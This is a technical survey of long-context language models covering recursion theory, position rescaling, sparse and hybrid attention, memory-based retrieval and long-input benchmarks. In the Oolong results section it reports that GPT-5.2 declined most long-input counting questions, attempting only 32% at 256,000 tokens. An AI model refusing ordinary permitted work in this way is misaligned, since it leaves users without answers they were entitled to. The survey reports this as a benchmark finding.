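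They stated their main results under a better-known assumption, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be true. That hypothesis is false, because OpenAI and Anthropic independently published faster algorithms in October 2026 (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*). For formulas with *n* variables, these take time 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*), whereas nearly 2^*n* would be needed if the hypothesis were true.

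The document result still holds if the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is true. The false hypothesis implied this conjecture but did not follow from it, and Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, reports that the conjecture is still open. The best known algorithm for the problem is only slightly faster than comparing all pairs. Chukhin also proves, without any conjecture, that fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates need nearly *n*² gates to solve it, for lists somewhat longer than those in the conjecture. This is limited support for the conjecture, because such circuits are weak at counting and adding. Another reason for caution is that, in the same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams solved a different problem, 3SUM, in less than the quadratic time that researchers had long thought necessary.

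Alman and Yu show that a single attention unit can decide whether a set of *n* documents contains an orthogonal pair, meaning two documents with no keywords in common. The unit scores two documents at −3 log *n* for each keyword they share. After exponentiation, an orthogonal pair has a weight of 1 and every other pair has at most 1/*n*³. For 10,000 documents that is at most one trillionth, so an orthogonal pair stands out. But this construction has advantages that a trained model reading raw text lacks. Alman and Yu chose the parameters by hand, each document enters as a finished keyword list, and the last step inspects all *n* outputs at once.

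The lower bound applies to any algorithm, so it limits scaffolds as much as architectures. A system that sorts documents into groups and compares only documents in the same group will miss some pairs split between groups. As with the pairs of customers, a scaffold can use ordinary code for the comparisons if keyword lists are enough, but not if a model has to read the documents side by side.

### Recursion in separate contexts

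The strongest theoretical case for recursion comes from Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. In their setup, a model can pause and call itself on a subtask. The call starts in an empty context that contains only the subtask's description, may make further calls, and returns only its answer. The paused contexts wait in storage, so the model's window needs to hold just one context at a time. In the main theorem, O(*S*) means at most a fixed multiple of *S*, and *n* is the length of the input:

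For any *S*(*n*) ≥ *n*, TIME(2^O(*S*(*n*))) ⊆ RM(O(*S*(*n*)), ∞, ∞).

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a conventional computer can solve in 2^O(*S*(*n*)) steps. The right side is the set that a recursive model can solve if no single context exceeds O(*S*(*n*)) tokens. The infinity signs mean that the depth of nested calls and the total number of tokens are unlimited. The underlying model is an idealized transformer of constant size that divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring tokens.

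The idea is to recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. For example, a recursive model can simulate a simple computer that works along a tape of symbols. The symbol at a given place after step 1,000 depends only on that place and its two neighbours after step 999. The model can make a call for each of the three, and those calls can do the same for step 998. Each context holds the input, a step number and a place on the tape. Even a huge step number takes few tokens to write.

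For a problem that needs 2⁴⁰ steps (about 1.1 trillion), each recursive context needs room for the input plus some multiple of 40 tokens. Yang and colleagues show that without recursion, a context of *S* tokens can solve only problems that take up to roughly *S*² steps, so this problem would need a context of at least about a million tokens. A model that wrote down every step and kept them all in context would need about a trillion tokens.

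Summarization falls between the two. A model that repeatedly condenses a single sequence can solve the problems that a computer solves with *S*(*n*) units of memory, and Yang and colleagues prove that no other way of managing a single sequence does better. Recursion with a fixed number of levels has the same limit. Yang and colleagues include the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues here because those used a single level of subcalls. Only deep recursion is thought to solve more problems. This depends on an unproved belief in complexity theory that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Its advantage over a sequence with no summarization does not depend on that belief.

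Two conditions restrict what the theorem means for long inputs. The first is that the context must be at least as long as the input (*S*(*n*) ≥ *n*). Yang and colleagues point out that recursion doesn't shorten the text a call must read, and that it helps with a fact hidden in a long document only if the model has another way to retrieve the relevant part. The theorem therefore concerns long-horizon tasks. It gives no guarantee for a 10-million-token corpus and a 200,000-token window, where much depends on the search tools or code that select the text for each call.

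The other condition is unlimited time. In the tape example, each call makes three more, so going back 40 steps could take 3⁴⁰ calls, or about 12 billion billion. Storing answers for reuse would avoid most of the repeated calls, but the basic model has nowhere to store them. The nesting can also become exponentially deep.

### From possible to reliable

The theorem shows that suitable calls exist. It assumes that the model divides the problem correctly and that every subcall returns the right answer. Suppose an answer depends on 100 subcalls, each right 99% of the time, with independent errors and nothing to correct them. The chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To reach 90% overall, each call would have to be right 99.9% of the time. For the trillion-step problem, even a 50% chance of success requires an error rate of no more than about one in 1.6 trillion steps.

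Running each subcall three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate per subcall from 1% to about 0.03% and raises the chance that all 100 are right to 97%, but it takes three times as many calls. This again assumes that errors are independent, and a model that misreads an ambiguous sentence once may well misread it the same way all three times.

Tasks also differ in how much an error matters. In a search, one wrong rejection can discard the only branch that contains a solution. A single error matters less in counting. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 customer messages are complaints, and the model mislabels 1% of the complaints and 1% of the other messages. It misses 30 complaints and adds 70 false ones, so its total of 3,040 is only 1.3% too high, even though the chance of labelling every message correctly is practically zero.

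Yang and colleagues reply that a single long chain of reasoning has the same problem, since one mistake can spoil everything after it. They add that recursion discards a subtask's working, so confused reasoning can't carry over into other calls. But if the subtask's answer is wrong, the parent call still receives it.

Their experiments give stronger evidence that recursion reduces the context a model needs than that it makes the model reliable. They trained three small models of equal size to evaluate Go positions on a 4 × 4 board. The training data were the search steps of an exact solver, so the models learned a correct way of dividing the problem. The recursive model never had more than 54 tokens in view, compared with 595 for a model that condensed a single sequence and 16,356 for one that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model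 reproduced the solver's steps in only 38.5% of cases, though this was well above the condensing model's 5.6% and the step-by-step model's 1.0%.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the advantage. It proves that a model which sees the full sequence can imitate a recursive one with only slightly more layers and a constant factor more parameters, so recursion should help little on problems like those in training. On unfamiliar problems, seeing the full sequence can be harmful. If the result of an inner step happens to equal the final answer throughout training, the model can learn to copy that result instead of solving the problem, whereas a separate context hides the result. The argument assumes that a subtask's description contains everything needed to solve it. Dividing real text can easily violate this assumption,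 for example when a subtask includes the message "same problem as last week" but not the earlier message describing the problem.

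## Changing the model to read more

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from Alibaba's Qwen Team, accepts about a million tokens by combining three techniques. Rescaling the position encoding lets it read texts longer than those in its training. In a quarter of its layers, each token attends to only a selected part of the text. In the other layers, a memory of fixed size replaces attention. Other developers use the same techniques in different combinations.

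### Rescaling positions

In 2023, researchers at Meta proposed position interpolation, a simple way to keep the slow rotary pairs within the angles they reached in training. If a model trained on texts of *L* tokens has to read texts of *sL* tokens, it replaces every position *m* with *m*/*s*. This has the same effect as dividing every rotation speed by *s*:

θᵢ′ = θᵢ / *s*

With *s* = 4, a text of 32,768 tokens covers the range of angles that 8,192 tokens covered before. But the fastest pair, which used to turn 57 degrees from one token to the next, now turns only 14. Neighbouring tokens become harder to tell apart, so the model needs some further training.

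YaRN, published later the same year, slows only the pairs that need it. Let *rᵢ* = *L*θᵢ/2π be the number of full turns that pair *i* makes over the training length. The new speed is

θᵢ′ = γᵢθᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)θᵢ/*s*,

where γᵢ is 0 if the pair makes less than one turn, 1 if it makes more than 32, and (*rᵢ* − 1)/31 in between. In a model with 64 pairs, a base of 10,000 and training texts of 8,192 tokens, the 26 fastest pairs keep their speed, the 14 slowest slow down by the full factor, and the remaining 24 fall between. YaRN also multiplies every attention score by (0.1 ln *s* + 1)², which is 1.30 for *s* = 4. A lead of 10 points then becomes 13, more than the 11.4 needed to offset four times as many irrelevant tokens.

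In 2023, developers relied mainly on these rescaling methods to lengthen context windows. Position interpolation extended Llama models from 2,048 tokens to 32,768, and YaRN extended their successors from 4,096 to 128,000. Developers now train on much longer texts and use rescaling for the final extension. *Millie 2* (2026), for example, uses YaRN with a scale factor of *s* = 4 to extend Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from 262,144 tokens to 1,048,576.

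A model that can take in longer inputs doesn't always use them accurately. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives scores for a version of this model with full attention. On RULER, a set of synthetic tasks, it scored 99.8 between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens and 90.1 above 512,000. MRCR is harder because the conversation contains several near-identical requests and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. On that test it scored 94.2 at 256,000 tokens, 30.7 at 512,000 and 20.7 at a million. The sharp drop comes after 256,000 tokens, the length of the texts in the last stage of training.

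The Chinese company DeepSeek instead lengthened the training texts in stages, from 4,000 tokens to a million (*DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek-AI, 2026). The larger of its two models, V4-Pro, scored 83.5 on MRCR at a million tokens when it could reason at length before answering, and 44.7 when it could not. These scores are only roughly comparable with Qwen's, because the models and test settings differ. The gap between V4-Pro's two scores fits the theory that some long-input problems require many reasoning tokens.

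### Letting each token read a selection

Sparse attention saves work by letting each token attend to only part of the earlier text. Most recent designs choose that part with an indexer, a small and cheap imitation of attention. In one kind of layer in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the selection works as follows:

1. The layer merges the keys and values of the text into compressed entries, one for every four tokens.
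2. For the current token *t*, the indexer gives each earlier entry *s* a score, *I* = Σₕ *w*ₕ · max(0, *q*ₕ · *K*ₛ). Here *q*ₕ is the query of one of 64 small heads, *K*ₛ is the entry's compressed key, and *w*ₕ is a weight that depends on the current token.
3. The layer keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest scores. The token attends to those entries and to the 128 most recent tokens, which stay uncompressed.

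A million-token text has 250,000 entries, so the token reads about 0.4% of them. These layers alternate with layers that merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all of the resulting entries, about 7,800. V4-Pro's predecessor, V3.2, already used an indexer but scored individual tokens. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per generated token and 10% of the KV cache that V3.2 needs.

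*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) goes further by sharing work between layers. Some layers build a cache and select entries from it. Others reuse that cache but select again, and the rest reuse both the cache and the selection. Stored as 4-bit numbers, the shared cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 GB for a million tokens, compared with 328 GB for Llama-3-70B. DeepSeek's computation per generated token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

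Sharing selections between layers doesn't suit every architecture. In Qwen's models, three recurrent layers separate one attention layer from the next, and the Qwen Team found that neighbouring attention layers need rather different selections. Sharing one selection between two of them halved the indexer's work, but RULER scores fell below those of full attention. Scoring blocks of four tokens instead cut the work to a quarter with no loss.

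An indexer has to learn which tokens matter. The Qwen Team recorded how full attention distributed its weight over the text, then trained the indexer alone for 1,000 steps to reproduce that distribution. Using the indexer right after this training made the model clearly worse, but training the two together for another 8,000 steps restored the model's performance. The finished model selects up to 512 blocks of four tokens each, and at a million tokens its attention layers process a prompt 7.6 times as fast as full attention.

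Selection can also improve accuracy because it limits the dilution of attention. In the earlier example with a million irrelevant tokens, the relevant token receives about 2% of the attention. If an indexer selects that token and only 2,047 others, its share rises to about 91%. Qwen's results are consistent with this explanation. On MRCR, sparse attention scored slightly lower than full attention at 256,000 tokens (93.0 against 94.2) but higher at 512,000 (40.5 against 30.7).

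Selecting fewer tokens doesn't change the distances between them, so unfamiliar positions remain a problem. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (Fu, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes attention heads that each store only the tokens a router assigns to them and number those tokens consecutively. If each token goes to 8 of 32 heads, a head stores about a quarter of the text, and its position numbers go only about a quarter as high.

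### The cost of choosing

The indexer becomes the bottleneck on very long inputs, because it still scores every earlier entry for every token. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues, 2026) measured one attention layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. At 10 million tokens, the indexer took 98% of the time the layer needed to read the prompt.

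Latent sparse attention (LSA) groups keys with similar content into clusters of about eight. Each token compares its query with the average of each cluster, then reads the individual tokens in the clusters that match best. Many earlier methods group consecutive tokens instead, so a relevant token can have little effect on the average if its neighbours are irrelevant.

To test this idea, Kubicek and colleagues trained models of about 0.5 billion parameters from scratch, ending with texts of 128,000 tokens. Each model had 18 recurrent layers and six attention layers, and only the attention method differed. All the sparse methods read about 2,560 tokens for each query, so their RULER scores can be used to compare how well they select tokens.

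| Attention method | What it selects | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Everything | 53.9 | 38.1 | 34.7 |
| LSA | Clusters of similar tokens | 52.2 | 38.4 | 32.2 |
| Native Sparse Attention (NSA) | Blocks of 64 consecutive tokens | 39.4 | 25.2 | 19.2 |
| PISA | Similar blocks, found with a search tree | 56.2 | 26.6 | 14.6 |
| Sliding window | The most recent tokens | 26.7 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

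LSA stays within 2.5 points of full attention at 128,000 tokens, while NSA is 15.5 points behind. PISA beats full attention at 4,000 tokens, where it selects more than half of the text, but as inputs get longer its score drops faster than that of any other method that can reach distant tokens. These are weak models, since even full attention scores only 34.7. The experiment can't show whether LSA would stay as close to full attention in a large model.

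LSA can also replace the attention in an already trained model, which requires training only a small indexer and leaves the model's own parameters fixed. This form of LSA can use either a flat search or a tree search. The flat search scores every cluster, so its work per token still grows in proportion to the length of the text. The tree search starts with large groups of clusters and explores only the promising ones, so its work grows with the logarithm of the length. The tree search has been less accurate so far, at least on GLM-5.3-Flash, where it scored 55.8 on RULER at 10 million tokens and the flat search scored 66.8. If the tree search wrongly skips a group near the top of the tree, it can't reach any of the clusters inside that group.

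### Layers with a fixed-size memory

Hybrid models use ordinary or sparse attention in only some of their layers. In recent Qwen models, three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that stores the text read so far in a table of numbers, *S*, whose size never changes. For a new token with key *k* and value *v*, each head updates the table in three steps:

1. It fades the old contents slightly, replacing *S* with α*S*, where α is between 0 and 1.
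2. It looks up the value that the table now returns for this key and subtracts it from the new value, which gives an error *e* = *v* − *S*ᵀ*k*.
3. It corrects part of that error by adding β*ke*ᵀ to *S*. Here *ke*ᵀ is a table of every number in *k* multiplied by every number in *e*, and β is also between 0 and 1.

Suppose the table returns 5 for some key, and a new token pairs the same key with the value 8. The error is 3, and with β = 0.5 and no fading, the layer corrects half of it, so the table returns 6.5. A memory that added each new value would return 13. Gated DeltaNet can therefore revise what it has stored. The model learns to set α and β according to the text.

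Replacing most full-attention layers with recurrent layers saves memory. According to *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026), ten of the 40 layers in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B use full attention, with 2 KV heads of dimension 256. At 2 bytes per number, the KV cache takes 2 × 10 × 2 × 256 × 2 = 20,480 bytes per token, or about 20 GB for a million tokens. With the same attention in all 40 layers, it would take 82 GB. The recurrent layers also need the same amount of computation per token regardless of input length.

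The attention layers are still needed because a fixed-size state can't hold every detail of an arbitrarily long text. In the sliding-window model in the table above, the six attention layers could attend to only about 2,560 recent tokens, so the recurrent state had to store anything older. That model scored 3.0 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 34.7 when the same six layers could attend to the whole input.

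Hybrids can perform ordinary tasks as well as models with full attention in every layer. The Qwen Team trained three 25-billion-parameter models on the same data and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8, compared with 49.9 for the full-attention model. These benchmarks use short inputs, so they don't test memory over long distances.

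Developers disagree about whether to use explicit position encoding in the remaining attention layers. The Qwen Team kept rotary encoding because, after the final stages of training, models without it more often failed to stop writing. GLM-5.3-Flash has no explicit position encoding, so it needs no rescaling to read longer texts.

### Memory Sparse Attention

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MSA*, apply selection to whole documents and to a much larger store. They adapted Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to answer questions about collections of up to 100 million tokens. Memory Sparse Attention (MSA) works in five steps:

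1. Before any question arrives, the model reads each document separately and computes its keys and values. It also computes routing keys, which serve only for searching.
2. It divides each document into chunks of 64 tokens and stores one averaged key, value and routing key per chunk.
3. When a question arrives, the model compares each of its tokens with every routing key. A chunk's score is its best match with any token of the question, and a document's score is that of its best chunk.
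4. The model loads the averaged keys and values of the 16 highest-scoring documents and attends to them together with the question. Only the upper half of the layers do this, because the lower layers' representations proved too crude for finding documents.
5. The model writes the identifiers of the documents it wants, and the program adds their original text to the question. The search can repeat with this longer question until the model has enough evidence to answer.

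Averaging makes the store 64 times smaller. For 100 million tokens, the store takes about 169 GB, slightly more than the two 80 GB GPUs in the test could hold. The routing keys, about 56 GB, stay on the GPUs because the model uses them for every question. The rest stays in the computer's main memory until the model selects a document.

Each document's positions start again from zero, so they stay the same whether the collection holds ten documents or a million. The question starts at position 16, as if it followed 16 short items. This lets a model trained on 64,000 tokens search 100 million without using rotary angles that didn't occur in training. However, the numbering doesn't record the order of the documents. If every customer message were a separate document, the model would need dates in the text to work out which complaint came first.

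Chen and colleagues tested MSA on MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions with short passages that may answer them. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 5. As they increased the amount of stored text from 16,000 tokens to 100 million, the average grade fell 8.8%, from 4.023 to 3.669. The original Qwen3-4B's grade had dropped below 1.5 by 512,000 tokens.

This test demands very good search, because the model has to find the passage that answers a question among an enormous number of others, some on similar subjects. But the amount of evidence needed hardly grows with the collection, so in terms of information density the task is close to constant. The model doesn't have to count items across the collection or compare all pairs. The second test of long inputs, at up to a million tokens, used eight RULER tasks that all involve finding planted items. MSA scored 94.8% at a million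 tokens.

The choice of dataset may also make the system look better than it is, because the 100-million-token result comes from MS MARCO alone. In a final stage of training, Chen and colleagues lengthened the contexts and cleaned the data. The grade on MS MARCO then rose from 3.197 to 4.141, while the grade on each of the other three datasets they compared rose by less than 0.1. They attribute the gain to the longer contexts, but it could also have come from a closer match between the cleaned data and MS MARCO.

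MSA, using a model with 4 billion parameters, averaged 3.760 across nine question-answering datasets. The best conventional retrieval system that Chen and colleagues built averaged 3.580, although its model had 235 billion parameters. At least one conventional system beat MSA on five of the nine datasets, with the widest gap on MuSiQue, where answers require several linked facts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that MSA struggles when pieces of evidence in different documents depend closely on each other.

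### Windows of 10 million and 100 million tokens

When Meta released Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, it said the model had a window of 10 million tokens, although it had trained the model on texts of 256,000 tokens. To help Scout handle longer inputs, Meta left position encoding out of some layers and had the model sharpen its attention as inputs grew. Meta showed that Scout could find a planted sentence and use long stretches of code to predict what followed. Neither result shows that a model can answer difficult questions about 10 million tokens. On Fiction.LiveBench, an outside test with questions about long stories, Scout answered about 16% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens, less than half its training length.

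Tests suggest that 10 million tokens is still hard for newer models. Kubicek and colleagues used YaRN with a factor of about 40 to stretch the context window of Qwen3.8-27B. At 10 million tokens, the model scored 59.9 on RULER with full attention and 63.9 with LSA. They ran only 20 prompts for each of RULER's 13 tasks at that length, so the four-point gap could be due to chance.

The second test by Kubicek and colleagues, PaperTrail, is closer to real research. They planted invented facts in a large collection of recent scientific papers and asked questions that require finding the facts and, in the harder cases, connecting them across several papers. At 10 million tokens, the same model scored 19.8 with full attention and 29.1 with LSA. Producing the first token of an answer on eight H200 GPUs took 76 minutes with full attention and about 8 minutes with LSA.

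In August 2024, the American start-up Magic announced LTM-2-mini, a model with a window of 100 million tokens. The company criticized tests in which a planted sentence stands out from its surroundings, and proposed an alternative called HashHop. The prompt consists of pairs of random strings, and the model has to follow a chain from one string to the next. Meaning and prior knowledge can't help, so the model must be able to look up any pair.

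Magic said its design needed only a small fraction of one H100's memory for 100 million tokens. Jelassi and colleagues' counting argument doesn't rule this out, since 100 million random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contain about 195 MB of information. But the published results came from a model trained on random strings, and Magic described its prototype for writing code as far smaller than leading models. Magic published neither the architecture nor the model with the announcement, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

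Research since then has made partial progress. Kubicek and colleagues compare 19 other sparse-attention methods, and the longest accuracy test they list for any of these used 16 million tokens. MSA reached 100 million tokens on ordinary text, but with a model that searches for a few documents and then reads them.

### Retrieval inside the model

That procedure works much like the retrieval systems that developers build around models. Both index the material, compare the question with the index and read only the best matches. MSA also inserts the original text of the chosen documents into the prompt. When Chen and colleagues removed this step from a version of the system, its average grade on four datasets fell from 3.694 to 2.325, because the compressed store, though good enough for locating documents, was too coarse for answering questions.

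Other forms of sparse attention follow the same pattern with single tokens or blocks instead of documents. They also borrow methods from search engines. LSA clusters keys and searches the clusters. Kubicek and colleagues cite another method that links keys in a nearest-neighbour graph, a common structure in databases for similarity search.

With this shared design, the model can't use a passage that the index ranks too low. A fixed-size selection also covers a smaller share of the input as the input grows. Given 10,000 customer messages of 100 tokens each, a layer that selects 2,048 tokens can read about 20 whole messages. Kubicek and colleagues found that selecting 4,096 tokens preserved accuracy past a million tokens better than smaller selections did.

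Average scores can hide difficulty with tasks that depend on the whole input. One RULER task asks for the most common words in a long list, which requires some form of counting. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at a million tokens, the method in *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* stayed close to full attention on RULER overall but lost accuracy on this task. The task was also among those where scores fell most in Kubicek and colleagues' tests, but full attention declined on it there too, so selection can't be the only cause.

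Unlike a search that runs once before the model starts, sparse attention makes a new selection for every token and in many layers, so an early result can guide a later choice. The model can also combine information as it reads, for example by keeping a running count, before it reaches the question. In most designs, a stored key also reflects the text before it, so the key for "same problem as last week" can carry information from the earlier message. MSA loses this last advantage across documents because it reads each one separately.

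The model also needs more computation and memory than a keyword search, because it must process the entire input before selecting from it and must keep the results in memory. A keyword search can scan the original files without calling a model. MSA reduces the computation per question by processing the collection once and reusing the stored results for every later question, much as a search engine builds its index in advance.

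## Tests of accuracy as the input grows

Many of the best scores for long-context models come from tests in which the model has to find planted facts. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that the model can do tasks that depend on the whole input. Longer inputs also tend to be harder in other ways, such as having more similar passages to confuse or more items to count, so measuring the effect of length alone takes careful design.

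### Needle tests, RULER and Oolong

A needle test hides one sentence in a long text on other subjects and asks a question that only this sentence answers. In an example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the long text is a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham. The question is "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the planted sentence says the advice was to write every week. The model needs only that sentence, however long the text is. The question and the planted sentence also share several words, so the model can find the answer largely by matching them.

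In NoLiMa, a variant of the needle-in-a-haystack test, the question shares few words with the planted sentence. In one item, the planted sentence mentions that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. As the text grows, scores fall much more on NoLiMa than on the standard test.

RULER combines several synthetic tasks. Some are needle tests with one or more facts. In another, assignments such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 are scattered through the text, and the model has to name every variable with the value 12345. The chain doesn't grow with the text, so the density is again constant. A third kind of task, finding the most common words in a long list of random nouns, is closer to linear, but a model might find them from a sample of the list, and recognizing a repeated word takes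 no judgement.

The synthetic half of *Oolong* is linear by design. Bertsch and colleagues started from ten collections of short texts with known labels, such as text messages marked as spam or not. They built the test in three steps:

1. They removed every text that two modest models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, both labelled wrongly. This took out less than 1% of each collection and left texts that are easy to label one at a time.
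2. They added a date and a user number to each text and joined enough texts to fill about 95% of the target length, without showing the labels.
3. They wrote 25 questions about each list. With two lists from each of the eight collections in the final test, this gave 400 questions at every length.

One collection consists of app reviews. An entry might be "Great app! Works really well with Galaxy note 5" or a complaint about a crash. The model has to answer questions such as how many reviews are positive. Harder questions cover only certain users, or concern how the mix of labels changed after a given date.

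For the Dungeons & Dragons half, Bertsch and colleagues took the answers from fans of the show *Critical Role*, who had counted dice rolls and spells by hand. A typical question is how many rolls there were in an episode. Episode transcripts average 55,000 tokens. The models had apparently not memorized these statistics, since none of the three tested got more than 6 of 100 questions right when given the episode number without the transcript.

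### Finding a fact and counting many

*Oolong* scores fall well before the window is full.

| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 tokens | Synthetic, 32,000 | Synthetic, 128,000 | Transcripts, 55,000 | Transcripts, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
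| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

A high retrieval score does not reliably predict performance on other long-input tests. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR, the test with several near-identical requests, but scored far below its predecessor, GPT-5, on *Oolong*. Most of the difference came from refusals. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the synthetic questions, while GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%. GPT-5.2 was more accurate on the questions it attempted (52.8% compared with 44.5%), but it got only about 17% of all the questions right, compared with about 37% for GPT-5.

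Other models reached their output limits while still reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so without answering on 64% of the synthetic questions at 256,000 tokens, although these inputs filled only a quarter of its context window. DeepSeek-R1 tended to label every entry before deciding which ones mattered, and more than half of its attempts ended without an answer. Needle questions do not need more reasoning as the input grows, but the proofs for the majority problem suggest that counting does, and these results are consistent with that.

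Labelling errors explain little of the decline. When Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label next to every entry, so that the models only had to select and count entries, scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. The gain was no larger on long inputs than on short ones. An ordinary program could count the printed labels without error.

Some of the decline on counting questions comes from the scoring rule, which scores an answer that is off by *d* as 0.75^*d*. A list of text messages holds about 130 entries at 8,000 tokens and about 2,100 at 128,000. A model whose count is off by 1% misses by about 1 on the shorter list and scores 0.75, but misses by 21 on the longer list and scores 0.002. The two answers are equally useful to someone who wants to know roughly how many customers complained. The rule doesn't apply to questions whose answer is a label, a date or a comparison, so it can't explain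 the decline on those.

### Length without added difficulty

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler into short problems, between the facts and the question, to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, programming and a simple task called variable summation, which lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. They also had two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, repeat the facts and the question word for word to check that the models could still find them.

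When 30,000 tokens of essays were added as filler, Llama could still locate multiple-choice problems but was worse at solving them. It repeated 970 of 1,000 problems perfectly, as many as without filler, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2 points.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which contain nothing to mislead a model. At 30,000 spaces, Llama's accuracy on variable summation still fell by 48 points. They also ran an experiment in which they blocked attention to the filler. The models could then attend only to the facts and the question, as in the short version, but the two were 30,000 positions apart. Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% on variable summation and from 57% to 7% on programming. Mistral lost between 8 and 34 points, depending on the task.

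These experiments isolate different causes. When the filler is blocked, the model can't attend to it, so the drop in accuracy must come from the greater distance between the facts and the question. Du and colleagues also put the spaces before the facts, which kept the facts right next to the question. With rotary encoding, the distance between them was then the same as in the short version, so the remaining drop, up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, must come from the additional tokens. Both effects are real in these two models, but their size in ordinary use is uncertain, because training rarely includes 30,000 blank spaces or an empty gap of that length.

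The commercial models of the time generally lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on variable summation, 7 points on mathematics and 1 point on multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. A Claude model lost 68 points on multiple-choice questions and ended at about 15%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so it must often have failed to choose an option. Du and colleagues could not block attention inside these models and did not measure how well they repeated the facts.

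Shortening the input recovered much of the loss. Du and colleagues asked the model to copy out the relevant facts, then gave it only those facts and the question in a new call. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, Mistral's accuracy on mathematics rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on two RULER question-answering tasks. The method works only if the model finds the right facts, and it doesn't help if most of the input is relevant.

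Chroma tested 18 models from mid-2025 and earlier, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on needle tests that kept the question the same as the text grew. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question. The models answered these less similar questions well on short texts, so the questions were not too hard for them.

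Chroma also planted sentences that resembled the answer. When the question asked for the best writing tip from a college classmate, one of these distractors gave a professor's best tip and another gave the classmate's worst. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it more, and the loss grew as the input got longer. When they failed, the Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often confidently gave a wrong one.

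All 18 models found the needle more easily when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when the text was a coherent essay of the same length, so accuracy can't depend only on the number of tokens. This result is less expected, since one might expect a planted sentence to stand out more in an orderly argument, and Chroma offers no explanation for it.

In a more realistic test, Chroma used 306 questions about earlier conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model saw either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. The test does not show how much of the difference in accuracy came from having to find the relevant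 parts and how much from having to use them in a long context.

Chroma sells a retrieval database, so it benefits if long prompts look unreliable. But it published its code, and Du and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different design.

### Retrieval among 10,000 documents

Needle tests usually surround one relevant sentence with unrelated text, but a search through real documents turns up many that look relevant. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can pick the right document from a large collection in its context window, as a search engine would.

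The test used 400 questions from each of several standard search datasets. For each question from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, and HotpotQA, whose questions need linked facts, it included the document that answers the question and 24 similar documents that a search model had ranked highly. This made 10,000 documents per dataset, or about a million tokens for MS MARCO. Each document had a random four-digit code, and the model had to write the code of the right document.

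The paper's own model, BlockSearch, adapts Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model. Like MSA, it reads each document separately and restarts the position count for each, so longer collections produce no unfamiliar rotary angles. It was trained on collections of only 256 documents to test how far beyond that size it could go. For comparison, a dense retriever was trained from the same model. It turns each document and each question into a list of numbers and picks the document whose list is closest to the question's.

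The table gives the percentage of questions for which the first choice was the right document. Gollapudi and colleagues also tested MSA and Gemini 3 Flash. MSA has about seven times as many parameters as BlockSearch and had far more long-context training. Gemini 3 Flash is a commercial model from Google that had no training for the task.

| Method | MS MARCO, 500 documents | 5,000 | 10,000 | HotpotQA, 500 documents | 5,000 | 10,000 |
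|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 95.5 | 38.5 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 79.5 |
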